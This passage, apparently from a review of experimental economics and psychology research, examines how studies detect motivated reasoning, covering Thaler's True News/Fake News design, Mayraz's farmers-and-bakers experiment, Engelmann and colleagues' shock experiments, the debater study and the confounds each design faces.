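Seth Hill adapted the design to politics in 2017 by giving people imperfect signals about the truth of factual political statements. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used a version of it in *Bayesian or biased?* to test whether more reflective people reason in a more partisan way, as Kahan's theory predicts. In their first study, 501 Americans judged 16 statements from fact-checking websites, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Eight statements would favour Democrats if true, eight would favour Republicans, and half of each set were true. After each judgment, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two-thirds of the time. They later judged all the statements again.

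Each person has their own benchmark. A Republican who gives the unemployment claim a 60 percent chance should go to 75 percent after TRUE or 43 percent after FALSE. A Democrat who starts at 40 percent should go to 57 or 25 percent. People with a partisan bias would move too far towards answers that suit their party, or not far enough towards answers that don't.

This design also has something like a built-in control, because the same signal is usually good news for one party and bad news for the other. If everyone trusted TRUE more than FALSE, that would affect Democrats and Republicans alike.

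Across two studies, Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking deviated from Bayes' rule in a more partisan way. The higher scorers' posteriors were closer to the Bayesian benchmark overall. This counts against the idea that reflection makes partisan bias worse, at least for simple signals. Kahan's experiments used data and arguments that a clever partisan could pick apart, which isn't possible when the signal is just the word TRUE.

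Tappin and colleagues didn't remind people of their first answers or of the signals when asking them to judge the statements again. Someone who had forgotten a signal would look conservative. If people forgot unwelcome signals more often than welcome ones, they would seem to have discounted the unwelcome ones.

### Small motives and large errors

Conservatism can be much larger than any effect of a motive. If a motive multiplies the odds by a fixed factor at every update, the difference between Mobius and colleagues' two main coefficients corresponds to a factor of about 1.04, enough to move a belief from 50 percent to 51. Conservatism left the same students about 16 points short of the 75 percent that a good signal justified. Thaler argues that this is why many studies fail to find motivated reasoning, and avoids the problem by using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing.

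Much of the conservatism comes from people who don't change their answer after a signal. This happened after about 36 percent of signals in Mobius and colleagues' full sample and 41 percent in Coutts's experiment. When Coutts looked only at answers that had changed, the conservatism disappeared. Unchanged answers show no response to either kind of news, so they also shrink any difference between the average responses to good and bad news.

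Researchers must also decide what to do with people whose beliefs move in the wrong direction. Someone who becomes more confident after bad news may have misunderstood the task or may be thinking wishfully. The asymmetry that Mobius and colleagues found remained when they included these people, at 0.26 against 0.21. According to Coutts, Buser and colleagues (2018) found signs of optimism in their data when they included wrong-way updates. Excluding those updates can therefore remove some of the behaviour the study was meant to detect, so it seems best to report results with and without them.

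### Noise in the reported prior

People often report their priors carelessly or round them off. This lowers the estimate of δ, because the reported prior then predicts the posterior less well. It can also create a false asymmetry.

Suppose that everyone follows Bayes' rule, that a typical prior is 36 percent, and that signals are right two-thirds of the time. If noise in the reported priors lowers the estimated δ from 1 to 0.9, the regression leaves a tenth of the prior's log odds unexplained, which is about −0.06 for a prior of 36 percent. The signal coefficients absorb this amount, so good signals seem to raise beliefs too little and bad ones seem to lower them too much. The estimates are about 0.92 for good news and 1.08 for bad, instead of 1 for both. If a typical prior were 64 percent, the same noise would make people look optimistic.

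Coutts's participants had an average prior of 36 percent, and the estimate of δ was 0.91, so noise could have contributed to the gap in that study. But Coutts reports that using participants' earlier beliefs to correct for the noise didn't change the results.

Researchers commonly correct for noise in reported priors with an instrument, which is something that affects people's true priors but is unrelated to errors in reporting them. Mobius and colleagues randomly assigned students to nine versions of the quiz, some much harder than others, and students who took a harder version were less confident. Using quiz difficulty as an instrument raised δ from 0.92 to 0.96 and left the signal coefficients almost unchanged, at 0.37 and 0.29.

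Barron used the assigned prior and the draws so far to calculate what each participant should have believed at every stage. Using these calculated beliefs as the instrument raised δ from 0.86 to 0.99 in one group, so the apparent neglect of the prior was probably noise. The signal coefficients changed little, as expected when the priors are spread evenly around 50 percent.

### Doubts about the stated accuracy

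Participants may not believe the experimenter about how accurate the signals are. Someone who thinks that a 75 percent accurate signal is right only 60 percent of the time will have a responsiveness of 0.37 to both good and bad news, close to what Mobius and colleagues found. They argue against this explanation by pointing out that the same students responded much more to signals about the robot.

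Doubts about the stated accuracy can produce an asymmetry, just as suspicion of a hostile source can. The person in the worked example, whose responsiveness is 0.77 to good news and 0.56 to bad news, could be a Bayesian who thinks that good news goes to only 60 percent of people in the top half and to 26 percent of people in the bottom half.

Researchers can reduce these doubts by using a procedure that is easy to picture and testing whether participants understand it. They can also ask participants how accurate they think the signals are, as Tappin and colleagues did in their second study, and calculate the Bayesian benchmark from the answers, though a motive can distort those answers too. A neutral question with the same kind of signal will reveal general distrust of the procedure, but not a suspicion that applies only to the question people care about, such as that experimenters are reluctant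 to tell participants they did well.

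## Asking whether an uninformative message is true

Thaler (2024, *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*) avoids the problem of conservatism by giving participants messages that call for no change of belief, so they can't update too little. If they still trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, conservatism can't explain the difference.

Each round starts with a factual question that has a numerical answer. In one round, Thaler told participants that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. The answer was 53. Participants gave their median, the number they thought the true rate was equally likely to be above or below, and earned more points the closer it was to the true rate.

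A computer then chose at random between two sources, True News and Fake News. True News always reported correctly whether the rate was above or below the participant's guess, and Fake News always reported the opposite. Someone who had guessed 55 would read either that the answer was greater than 55 or that it was less than 55, without being told the source. Participants estimated the probability that the message came from True News, in steps of 10 percent, and the quadratic rule determined their points for this estimate.

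Thaler assumes that Republicans would like to believe that crime got worse under Obama, and Democrats that it got better. A Republican with a directional motive should therefore trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" message, and a Democrat should do the reverse.

### Why a Bayesian learns nothing about the source

Let g be the probability that a participant gives to the rate being above their guess. True News sends "greater than" if the rate is above the guess, which has probability g. Fake News sends it if the rate is below the guess, which has probability 1 − g. By Bayes' rule,

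odds of True News after "greater than" = prior odds × g/(1 − g)

odds of True News after "less than" = prior odds × (1 − g)/g

If the guess is the participant's median, g is 1/2 and both likelihood ratios are 1. A Bayesian who thought the sources equally likely will still give each 50 percent, whichever message arrives. Her views on crime don't matter, because her guess already reflects them. A Republican whose median is 60 and a Democrat whose median is 48 read different messages, but neither can infer anything about the source.

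A motive multiplies these odds by a further factor D, which is above 1 for a welcome message and below 1 for an unwelcome one. Thaler writes its logarithm as

log D = φ × (m(true) − m(false))

Here m measures how attractive the person finds the possibility that the message is true or that it is false, and φ is their susceptibility, or how much these wishes distort their reasoning. Suppose D is 1.2 for a welcome message and 1/1.2 for an unwelcome one. Someone who starts out thinking each message is 50 percent likely to be true will then put the probability at 54.5 percent for the welcome message and 45.5 percent for the unwelcome one, a gap of 9 points.

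Common errors in updating don't produce a gap. In the regression that researchers use for good and bad news, the coefficient on the signal multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero for an uninformative message. Conservatism therefore has no effect, even if people are more conservative about bad news than good. Giving the prior too much or too little weight changes the answer, but by the same amount after either message. For example, someone who starts out 60 percent sure that the source is True News, and gives that prior one and a half times its proper weight, will say 65 percent whichever message they get.

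### Results and replication

Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed simple checks of attention and comprehension. They answered nine political questions on topics such as refugees and crime, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws, and one about how well they had done in the study. They also answered three neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States and a number the computer would draw at random. The political analysis uses the 897 participants who rated one party above the other.

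They judged messages that favoured their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. Messages on neutral topics fell in between, rated about 4 points below welcome political messages and 5 points above unwelcome ones. The gap also grew with partisanship. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rates the parties equally and 14 points for someone who gives one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero.

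Participants also trusted false messages 6.0 points more than true ones on political topics. True News always points from a person's guess towards the right answer, and Fake News points further away. If a Republican guessed as high as 60 on the murder question because she wanted the answer to be high, the same wish would make her trust Fake News when it reported that the answer was higher still. The difference was about 3.4 points after Thaler controlled for which party each message favoured, and it didn't appear on neutral topics. It doesn't mean that people find false news more believable in general, because real news rarely tells them whether the answer is above or below their current guess.

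Half the participants could revise their guesses after reading the message. They followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and messages that moved them away from the average participant's guess more often than messages that moved them towards it. So the messages polarized participants slightly despite containing no information.

Most participants evidently didn't work out that the messages were uninformative. Answering 50 percent every time guarantees 75 points per message, but participants averaged about 66, mostly because their answers were scattered widely around 50. This noise doesn't bias the comparison unless it favours one side, and with 7,902 political answers, the average gap is still estimated precisely.

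In July 2019 Thaler ran a preregistered replication with 1,050 new participants. The gap was 7.1 points (standard error 1.2) on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points (standard error 1.0) on new and reworded ones. Participants again trusted false messages more than true ones. But the murder question didn't produce a significant gap this time, and neither did the questions on gender and media bias, though each question had fewer answers than in 2018. The replication is important because Thaler registered the main experiment only in May 2020, nearly two years after collecting the data.

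### If the guess isn't the median

A message that the rate is greater than 55 comes from True News exactly when the rate is above 55, so judging the source means answering the original question again. After a "greater than" message, a Bayesian who considered the two sources equally likely will report that the message came from True News with probability g, her prior probability that the rate is above 55. This is 50 percent only if her guess was her real median.

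If her guess was at the 45th percentile of her beliefs, g is 0.55. She will think a "greater than" message is 55 percent likely to be true and a "less than" message 45 percent likely. This 10-point gap is as large as Thaler's main result. A tiny error in her guess can produce it. Suppose she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the rate is below 50 and a 25 percent chance that it is above 60, with the rest spread evenly in between. Her median is then 55, and her 45th percentile is 54.

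Errors in people's guesses would mimic a motive only if they went against the person's own party, with Republicans guessing below their true medians on the murder question and Democrats above theirs. Random errors would cancel out. Shading a guess towards the party, as in expressive responding, would have the opposite effect. A Republican who says 56 when her median is 55 should trust "less than" more than "greater than", which could hide a real motive.

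People may err in the required direction if they report their mean instead of their median. Someone who thinks her own side is probably right but gives the other side's view some chance may have a mean closer to the other side's view than her median is. To check for this, Thaler also asked for the lower and upper quartiles, and looked separately at the 32 percent of political guesses that lay exactly halfway between them. The gap was 9.9 points for those guesses and 8.3 for the rest, so skewed beliefs probably don't explain the result.

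But the check can miss some skewed beliefs. Suppose a Republican thinks the murder rate is equally likely to lie in each of four ranges, 42–50, 50–57, 57–60 and 60–64, and spreads her belief evenly within each range. Her median is 57 and her mean is 55. If she reports the mean, her guess falls exactly halfway between her quartiles of 50 and 60, so Thaler would classify her beliefs as unskewed. Yet she should think the message "greater than 55" has a 57 percent chance of being true, and "less than 55" a 43 percent chance. The check also depends on people reporting their quartiles with some care. They seem to have done so, since the range between the quartiles contained the right answer 46.6 percent of the time on political topics, close to the intended 50.

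The wording of the question could also cause errors in the required direction. The question mentions the 2008 murder rate of 54, which lies between the Republicans' average guess of 55.9 and the Democrats' 49.6. If both groups moved their guesses towards that figure, Republicans' guesses would be too low and Democrats' too high. This can't account for the whole result, because three of the nine political questions gave no figure for comparison, and at least two of those three produced a significant gap. Thaler considers a similar shift towards the average participant's guess and points out that it should have affected the neutral topics too.

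Second thoughts are harder to rule out. The page with the message repeats the question, and reconsidering it might move people towards their party's position whichever message they see. Thaler replies that participants spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8). But we would also expect similar times if both messages prompted the same second thoughts. A better test would be to ask people to reconsider their guess before showing them any message.

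Participants could also gain by misreporting their guess. Someone who thinks every value from 0 to 20 is equally likely can expect 95 points for guessing 10, and another 75 for judging the message. If she guesses 20 instead, she can expect only 90 for the guess, but she'll know that "less than 20" is true and earn 100 for saying so. Thaler compared the first round, when participants didn't yet know they would have to judge a message, with later rounds. Neither guess scores nor judgment scores differed much between them, so few people seem to have used this trick.

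### If participants misunderstand the sources

Some participants might interpret the label "Fake News" differently, as a source that is right half the time. They should still see no difference between the messages, because such a source is equally likely to send either one.

Participants might instead imagine a source that is hostile to their party. Suppose a Republican thinks that, on the murder question, Fake News sends "less than" as its message 80 percent of the time, whatever the truth is. She should then trust "greater than" at 71 percent and "less than" at 38 percent, a gap of 33 points even if she has no directional motive. This is the same suspicion of a hostile source as in the equivalence problem. The design is supposed to exclude it by telling participants that Fake News never tells the truth.

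To test whether participants thought Fake News was biased, Thaler compared those who trusted their messages equally. They followed welcome and unwelcome messages about equally often when they revised their guesses, though Thaler grants that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants did think it was biased. The Republican in the example would also pass this test, because she learns nothing about the murder rate from a source that sends "less than" regardless of the truth.

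A later version of the design, in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler 2021), deals with the problem better by giving each person two messages, one true and one false. People always saw both "greater than" and "less than", so their beliefs about how often a source would send each one no longer mattered. They still put more trust in the message that suited their party.

Participants may also have understood everything and used their judgment of the message to cheer for their party. With such small stakes, this would have cost them almost nothing. Thaler argues that people who were only cheering would already have done so in their first guess, leaving them no reason to move further towards their party in the second. That is reasonable if they had a fixed answer to display, but they might instead enjoy siding with their party each time a message gives them the chance. Repeating the experiment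 with a much larger prize would help settle this.

### Testing the motive and its direction together

The design measures only D, which combines a person's susceptibility with the strength and direction of their wish. The researcher has to assume the direction of the wish. A gap in the expected direction supports both the assumption and the existence of a motive. If no gap appears, people may have reasoned without bias, they may have had no wish about the answer, or the researcher may have grouped together people with opposite wishes.

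The assumption isn't always obvious. A Republican presumably doesn't want more people to be murdered, and might still like to learn that crime rose under a Democratic president. The political results suggest that the second wish is stronger, if both exist. Thaler has since used the design to find out which wishes matter.

| Subject of the message | Extra trust in the welcome message (percentage points) |
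|---|---|
| Politics, 2018 | 9.1 |
| Own performance, men, 2018 | 11.8 |
| Own performance, women, 2018 | 0.5 |
| Politics, 2019 | 5.3 |
| Own performance, 2019 | 8.5 |
| Good news about the world, 2019 | −0.2 |

*Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) uses the data from the 2018 experiment to compare men and women. Participants guessed how many of 100 other people they had outscored, then were told that the answer was greater or less than their guess. Men expected to beat 55 people and beat 49.5 on average, while women expected to beat 44.5 and beat about 45. Men trusted good news about their performance more than bad news, while women trusted both equally.

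Misreported medians are unlikely to explain this difference. On average, men's guesses lay 49.4 percent of the way from their lower quartile to their upper quartile, and women's lay 51.7 percent of the way. If people spread their beliefs evenly between the quartiles, these deviations from the midpoint would create a gap of less than 1 point for men and about 2 points in the other direction for women.

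Because men and women showed similar gaps on political questions, Thaler suggests that they are about equally susceptible to motivated reasoning but men have a stronger wish to have outperformed others. The data would also fit women being less susceptible but caring more about politics. An average near zero among women could also include some who leaned towards good news and others towards bad.

Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people distort their beliefs simply to feel better about the world. More than 1,500 participants answered questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. They judged good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news (standard error 0.7). This estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as the political one. The political and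 performance figures for 2019 come from the same data as the replication, so they aren't a further independent test.

In one follow-up survey, 69 percent of respondents expected such good news to make people happier. In another, with different respondents, only 36 percent expected people to bias their reasoning towards good news, and 30 percent expected the opposite. Thaler concludes that a belief can be pleasant without giving people a motive to distort the evidence for it. This result concerns other people's welfare, so the parents of a child with leukaemia may well respond differently to the survival rate.

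One topic, global poverty, went against the overall result: participants trusted bad news about it 11 points more than good news. Thaler suggests that the question also made participants think about politics or comparisons with other people. That may be right, but the explanation was made after the fact, and it shows that researchers can't always be sure which answer participants want to be true.

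The good-news experiment also helps to rule out a form of confirmation bias that the formulas above don't cover. A Republican who believes that murder increased and guesses 60 may feel that "greater than 60" agrees with her, while "less than 60" leaves the matter open. She might then trust the first message more without wanting it to be true. If people generally did this, those with overly optimistic guesses about the world should have trusted good news more than pessimists did, but Thaler found no such difference. On political topics, the gap in an earlier draft was 7.5 points among people whose guesses erred in their party's favour and 0.4 among the others. This suggests a cause specific to politics, which could be either a wish or a partisan habit of thought.

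### Messages unlike real news

Little and Nunnari call the design a "particularly sharp example" of testing for bias with signals that have a correct interpretation, but object that real information seldom tells people whether the truth is above or below their prior guess. Real news also contains arguments and comes from sources with reputations. Readers can find fault with an argument they dislike, which Thaler's participants couldn't do with a one-line message, so the effect of a motive might be larger with real news. It might also be smaller, because real news contains evidence that limits how far people can move towards the answer they want.

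*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* suggests that people expect others to reason this way. Thaler had some participants, called senders, choose which of the two messages to pass to another participant. When senders were paid more for being rated as truthful, they were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message if it suited the other participant's party than if the true message did. Senders whose pay didn't depend on the rating showed no such tendency. Their task at least resembles choosing what to share with an audience, though the messages were still about whether a number was too high or too low.

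The size of the effect outside the experiment depends on how often the motive influences a judgment. Someone who starts at 50 percent and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move to 80 percent without the motive, and to 83 percent if the motive applied a factor of 1.2 once. If the same factor applied to each of ten uninformative messages in a row, it would move them from 50 percent to 86. Participants in the main experiment saw only one message per question, so we can't tell from their answers whether the effect accumulates like this.

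## Assigning the desired conclusion at random

Thaler had to assume which answers participants wanted, and the assumption seems to have been wrong for global poverty. An experimenter can avoid guessing by creating the preference, randomly choosing who will gain if a claim is true and who will gain if it is false. Everyone then sees the same evidence and reports a belief.

Random assignment spreads people's priors and their trust in sources evenly across the groups, so if the groups' average beliefs differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. The researcher doesn't need to measure anyone's prior, know how strong the evidence is, or assume that people follow Bayes' rule. The comparison also detects a motive that already affects people's first reports.

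### When the assignment is itself evidence

The design works only if participants can't learn anything about the truth from the side they were given. Suppose a participant will receive $10 if a claim is true, but she suspects that experimenters prefer to promise money they won't have to pay. She thinks they attach the prize to 40 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. For her, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and should lower her probability that the claim is true from 50 percent to 40 percent. She would look pessimistic about something she wants to be true, although she is only following Bayes' rule. Letting participants draw the assignment themselves, as Coutts did with tokens, removes most of the reason for suspicion.

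Even an uninformative assignment can lead people to focus on different evidence. In experiments on pre-trial bargaining, participants who played the plaintiff predicted a higher award from the judge than those who played the defendant. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that each side may have concentrated on the arguments it would need and based its prediction on what it remembered. Researchers can test this by varying when people learn their role.

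### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz's own experiment kept all the evidence on the screen. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics. They looked at 12 charts of wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price at a later date, which could be anywhere between £4,000 and £16,000. In most sessions, "Farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000, and "Bakers" £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Everyone could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session, under a proper scoring rule. Mayraz paid each student for one chart chosen at random.

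Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123), a gap of nearly 4 percent of the possible range. Suppose the students' uncertainty had a standard deviation of £2,000 and both roles distort beliefs equally. If an indifferent person thought the true price was equally likely to be above or below a given value, a Farmer would put the chance of it being above at 54.5 percent, and a Baker at 45.5 percent. This 9-point gap is about the size of the one Thaler found between welcome and unwelcome political messages.

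The gap was £635 on the charts that students felt less sure about and £269 on the others. This fits a motive that multiplies probabilities, as in Little's formula. If the evidence supports a normal distribution of prices with mean μ and variance σ², and the motive multiplies the probability of each price x by e^(ψκx), the person ends up with a normal distribution that has the same variance and a mean of

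μ + ψκσ²

Here κ is the money a person gains for each pound the price rises, so κ is negative for Bakers, and ψ is how strongly the person's wishes affect their beliefs. A person who is nearly certain has a small σ², so their wishes hardly change their belief.

The accuracy bonus doesn't appear in this formula, but it does in a rival model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which people weigh the pleasure of expecting money against the loss from predicting badly. In that model, a bonus five times as large should cut the gap to a fifth. The gaps were £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The increase could easily be due to chance, but a fall to one fifth fits the data poorly (p = 0.014).

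There are two reasons for caution. First, Mayraz randomly assigned roles to 12 whole sessions, but the statistical tests treat each student as a separate case. Twelve sessions can be divided into two groups of six in 924 ways, so a test that reshuffled roles among sessions couldn't produce a p-value below about 0.001, yet Mayraz reports 0.0002. Second, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers found the opposite pattern when they reused the two roles.

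### Seeing the safe answer

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of stake. Most offered people a chance to win money, but many real cases of wishful thinking seem to involve something people dread.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. At any one time, one tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock to the wrist within eight seconds, whatever they had answered. Each person had helped to set the strength of the shock, which they rated at least 7 out of 10 for pain. The dangerous tilt changed during the experiment, so a general tendency to see left tilts would cancel out. Someone who wants to be safe should mistake dangerous patches for safe ones more often than the reverse.

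The next three experiments took place online and used losses from money that participants had received at the start. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy bonus, low and high | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | 60 | Electric shock | €1, €20 | 4.1 points |
| Tilt of one patch | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10, £8 | 16.5 points |
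| Overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 4.3 points |
| Whether most dots are red or blue | 407 | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 8.5 points |

All four differences were statistically significant, and in every experiment the difference was larger for patterns that were harder to identify. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for the easier patches and 8 for the hardest.

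Participants in the shock experiment also reported how confident they were, using the bet-or-lottery method. On average, they put the chance that they had seen a dangerous patch at 48.6 percent. Half of the patches were dangerous, so a group of Bayesians who knew this would have averaged 50 percent. The shortfall is small, but it suggests that participants' beliefs were biased as well as their answers.

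Raising the accuracy bonus as much as 200-fold didn't reduce the bias overall, even though people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. In the dot task, however, they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus did reduce the bias. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that payment helps only when it gets people to collect clearer evidence. This seems plausible, but people chose whether to count, so those who counted may have differed from the rest in other ways.

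Participants may also have thought that dangerous patterns were rare. Only a third of dangerous patterns led to a shock or loss, so participants experienced one on about one trial in six. Someone who assumed that the pattern was safe on every other trial would conclude that most patterns were safe. That person would favour the safe answer when unsure, especially on hard patterns, and a bigger bonus wouldn't change this. This would produce nearly all the results of the first four experiments without any wishful thinking.

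A fifth experiment, with 600 people, makes this explanation less likely. Half of them started with £16 and lost 50 pence every time a dangerous pattern appeared, so losses came as often as the patterns did. They were still about 14 points less accurate on those patterns. The other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence every time a lucky pattern appeared, with the same possible earnings. They were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that earned them money, which looks like mild pessimism.

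The contrast between losses and gains may explain why Barron, who offered people a £10 prize, found no wishful thinking. It doesn't explain Mayraz's result, since the students in that experiment also stood to gain money. If Engelmann and colleagues are right that anxiety matters most, experiments with prizes will tend to underestimate how much wishes distort beliefs about illness or financial ruin.

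### Debaters who don't choose their side

Competitive debating already assigns people a conclusion to defend. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. They filled in surveys just before and just after the debate.

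The surveys asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement would help one side. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 percent of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, which keeps confidence in their own speaking out of the estimate. The binarized scoring rule determined their payment for both answers. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

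Before anyone knew their side, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to argue for the proposition thought facts that suited it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than those assigned to argue against it did (standard error 1.1). They also rated the proposition's chance of winning in the other rooms 5.9 points higher (standard error 1.0). The two sides' charity choices hardly differed. After an hour of debate, in which each side heard the other's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8. At the online tournaments, the judges answered the same factual questions, and their average answer was about halfway between those of the two sides, so arguing for a motion and arguing against it seem to shift beliefs equally.

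The effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. The researchers suggest that publication bias and the choice of especially divisive topics may have inflated the laboratory effects.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Debaters want to win, and believing their case may help them do so. But they also spent 15 minutes thinking up reasons for one side. Someone who did this and didn't allow for how one-sided the search was would become more confident even without a motive to believe that side. Schwardmann and colleagues find that the number of arguments people had for their own side explains part of the effect. A group that listed arguments for an assigned side but never had to debate would help separate the two causes.

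### Convenient errors and selective scepticism

The experiments described so far assign people a conclusion to hope for. Two others compare people who have a reason to reach a certain conclusion with people who face the same problem but have no such reason.

In the 2019 version of *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler asked 198 people on Mechanical Turk to choose repeatedly between money for themselves and a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The donation appeared as a sum, such as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents. Without a zero in the sum, people chose the donation 58 percent of the time, and adding "+ 0" lowered that rate by 6 percentage points. For a second group, chosen at random, both options were donations to the same charity, and the extra zero made no difference. Participants in a separate test calculated such sums correctly at least 98 percent of the time, so poor arithmetic is unlikely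 to explain the effect. Displaying the total reduced the effect, and it disappeared only when people had to type the total in before choosing.

Exley and Kessler argue that people use the zero as an excuse, but the two choices also differ in difficulty. A person comparing two donations to one charity only has to pick the larger, but a person comparing their own money with a donation has to decide what each is worth to them, and this may make them easier to sway with irrelevant details. Adding about 55 cents raised the chance of choosing the donation by 28 percentage points when both options were donations and by only 11 when one was people's own money, so the totals determined the choice much less often when people's own money was involved. A choice between two different charities might be a closer control. The experiment also measures choices rather than beliefs, and hardly anyone can have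 believed that adding zero made the donation smaller.

Exley and Kessler (2024) report similar motivated errors in more complex problems, including ones where people fail to notice that several signals repeat the same information. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors"*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced all the published results from the original data and code, but couldn't run every robustness check because some participant data were missing.

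In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) studied how people interpret what others leave out. Suppose a sender knows whether you came first, second or third in a test. The sender can't lie but can stay silent, and earns more the better you think you did. The sender would reveal a first place, so silence means second or third. But then the sender would also gain by revealing a second place, so silence means third. If the sender instead earns more when you think you did badly, the same reasoning shows that silence means first.

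Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the sceptical reading of hidden information was pleasant or unpleasant. They also varied whether the information was neutral or concerned the person's own IQ test score, as they explain in their registration of the experiment, *Motivated vs. Skeptical Beliefs* (2022). People were less sceptical than in the neutral version when scepticism led to an unpleasant conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical when it led to a pleasant one.

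Differences in priors could explain some of this, because someone who expected to come first will be slow to accept that silence means third. But the same expectation should also have made people more willing to accept that silence means first. Hagenbach and Saucet found no such increase, although acceptance may already have been too high to rise much.

### Hedging, attention and guesses about the experimenter

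Students who hedged against their stakes would have narrowed the gap between the roles, because Farmers would have predicted lower prices and Bakers higher ones. When Mayraz asked students afterwards whether they had reported their best guesses, 13 admitted to adjusting some of them. The £452 estimate excludes these 13 students, and including them lowers it to £390.

Hedging might also explain the pessimism that Engelmann and colleagues found when people could gain money, since the pessimism was small and not significant among participants who said they liked taking risks. But the bonus was £1 for one trial out of 32, so it offered little insurance, and people facing losses had the same reason to hedge but showed the opposite pattern. The debaters had nothing to hedge, since they earned no extra money if a convenient fact turned out to be true.

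Assigning someone a stake also directs their attention. A Farmer who keeps picturing high prices may come to find them more plausible, whether or not she wants them. Mayraz sees no plausible way for such a bias to separate the groups, since both saw the same charts, but their stakes may have drawn their attention to different prices. A better test would ask some students to look out for high prices and others for low ones, without paying them for either. The screens did differ slightly, with an arrow pointing to £4,000 for Farmers, marking their costs, and to £16,000 for Bakers, marking the price of their bread. If students' predictions drifted towards the arrow, the true effect of the stakes was larger than £452.

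In the shock experiment, paying more attention to the dangerous tilt should have made people better at spotting it. Fear could have made them worse by distracting them, but distraction seems to explain little. If it were the cause, the bias should have been greatest on easy patterns, where people know soonest that they are in danger, and people should have done better overall when there was no threat. In trials without losses, accuracy was 2.7 points above the average for safe and dangerous patterns in the second experiment, and almost identical to it in the fourth.

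Some participants may have thought their answer could cause the loss. Engelmann and colleagues told them it couldn't and quizzed them on this, but 19 percent still answered a question about it incorrectly at the end. The result was about the same without those participants.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or name the one they like. Everyone in a Mayraz session had the same role, which made the comparison with the other role harder to guess. If students had thought the task impossible and picked a pleasant number, the gap between roles should have been largest among those with little confidence in their predictions, but it was £276 among them and £628 among the more confident. In the experiments with losses, raising the bonus from pennies to £8 or £10 should have weakened a preference for naming the safe answer, but it didn't.

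Debaters about to give a speech may well answer in character instead of reporting what they believe. Schwardmann and colleagues never asked them the same factual question twice, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on the gap in factual beliefs. Exley and Kessler can check whether participants were trying to please the researchers by looking at the group that chose between two donations. If participants guessed that the researchers wanted them to react to the zero, that guess should have affected this group too.

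### What stands in for political identity

Researchers cannot randomly assign party identity. Even if they could, they would also be assigning the prior beliefs that come from years of reading certain newspapers and trusting certain people. Merola complains that no one has cleanly manipulated partisan motives, and this is a large part of the difficulty.

Researchers therefore manipulate something close to identity, such as the party label on a policy, whether people must justify their views, or the reward for accuracy. *Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024) studied 1,162 people around Argentina's 2023 presidential election, randomizing whether they earned money for accurate economic forecasts and what they learned about the current figures. This design can show how payment or information changes the gap in forecasts between supporters of different candidates, but participants still chose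 which candidate to support.

A researcher could also pay people according to a political fact. Suppose a Republican starts with even odds that crime rose under a Democratic president, and a partisan motive multiplies those odds by 3, so she reports a 75 percent chance. A coin toss then decides whether she earns money if crime rose or if it fell, and wanting the money multiplies or divides her odds by 1.2. She will report 78 percent in the first case and 71 percent in the second. The difference shows the effect of the money but not of the partisan motive, because a Republican with no partisan motive and prior odds of 3:1 would give the same two answers.

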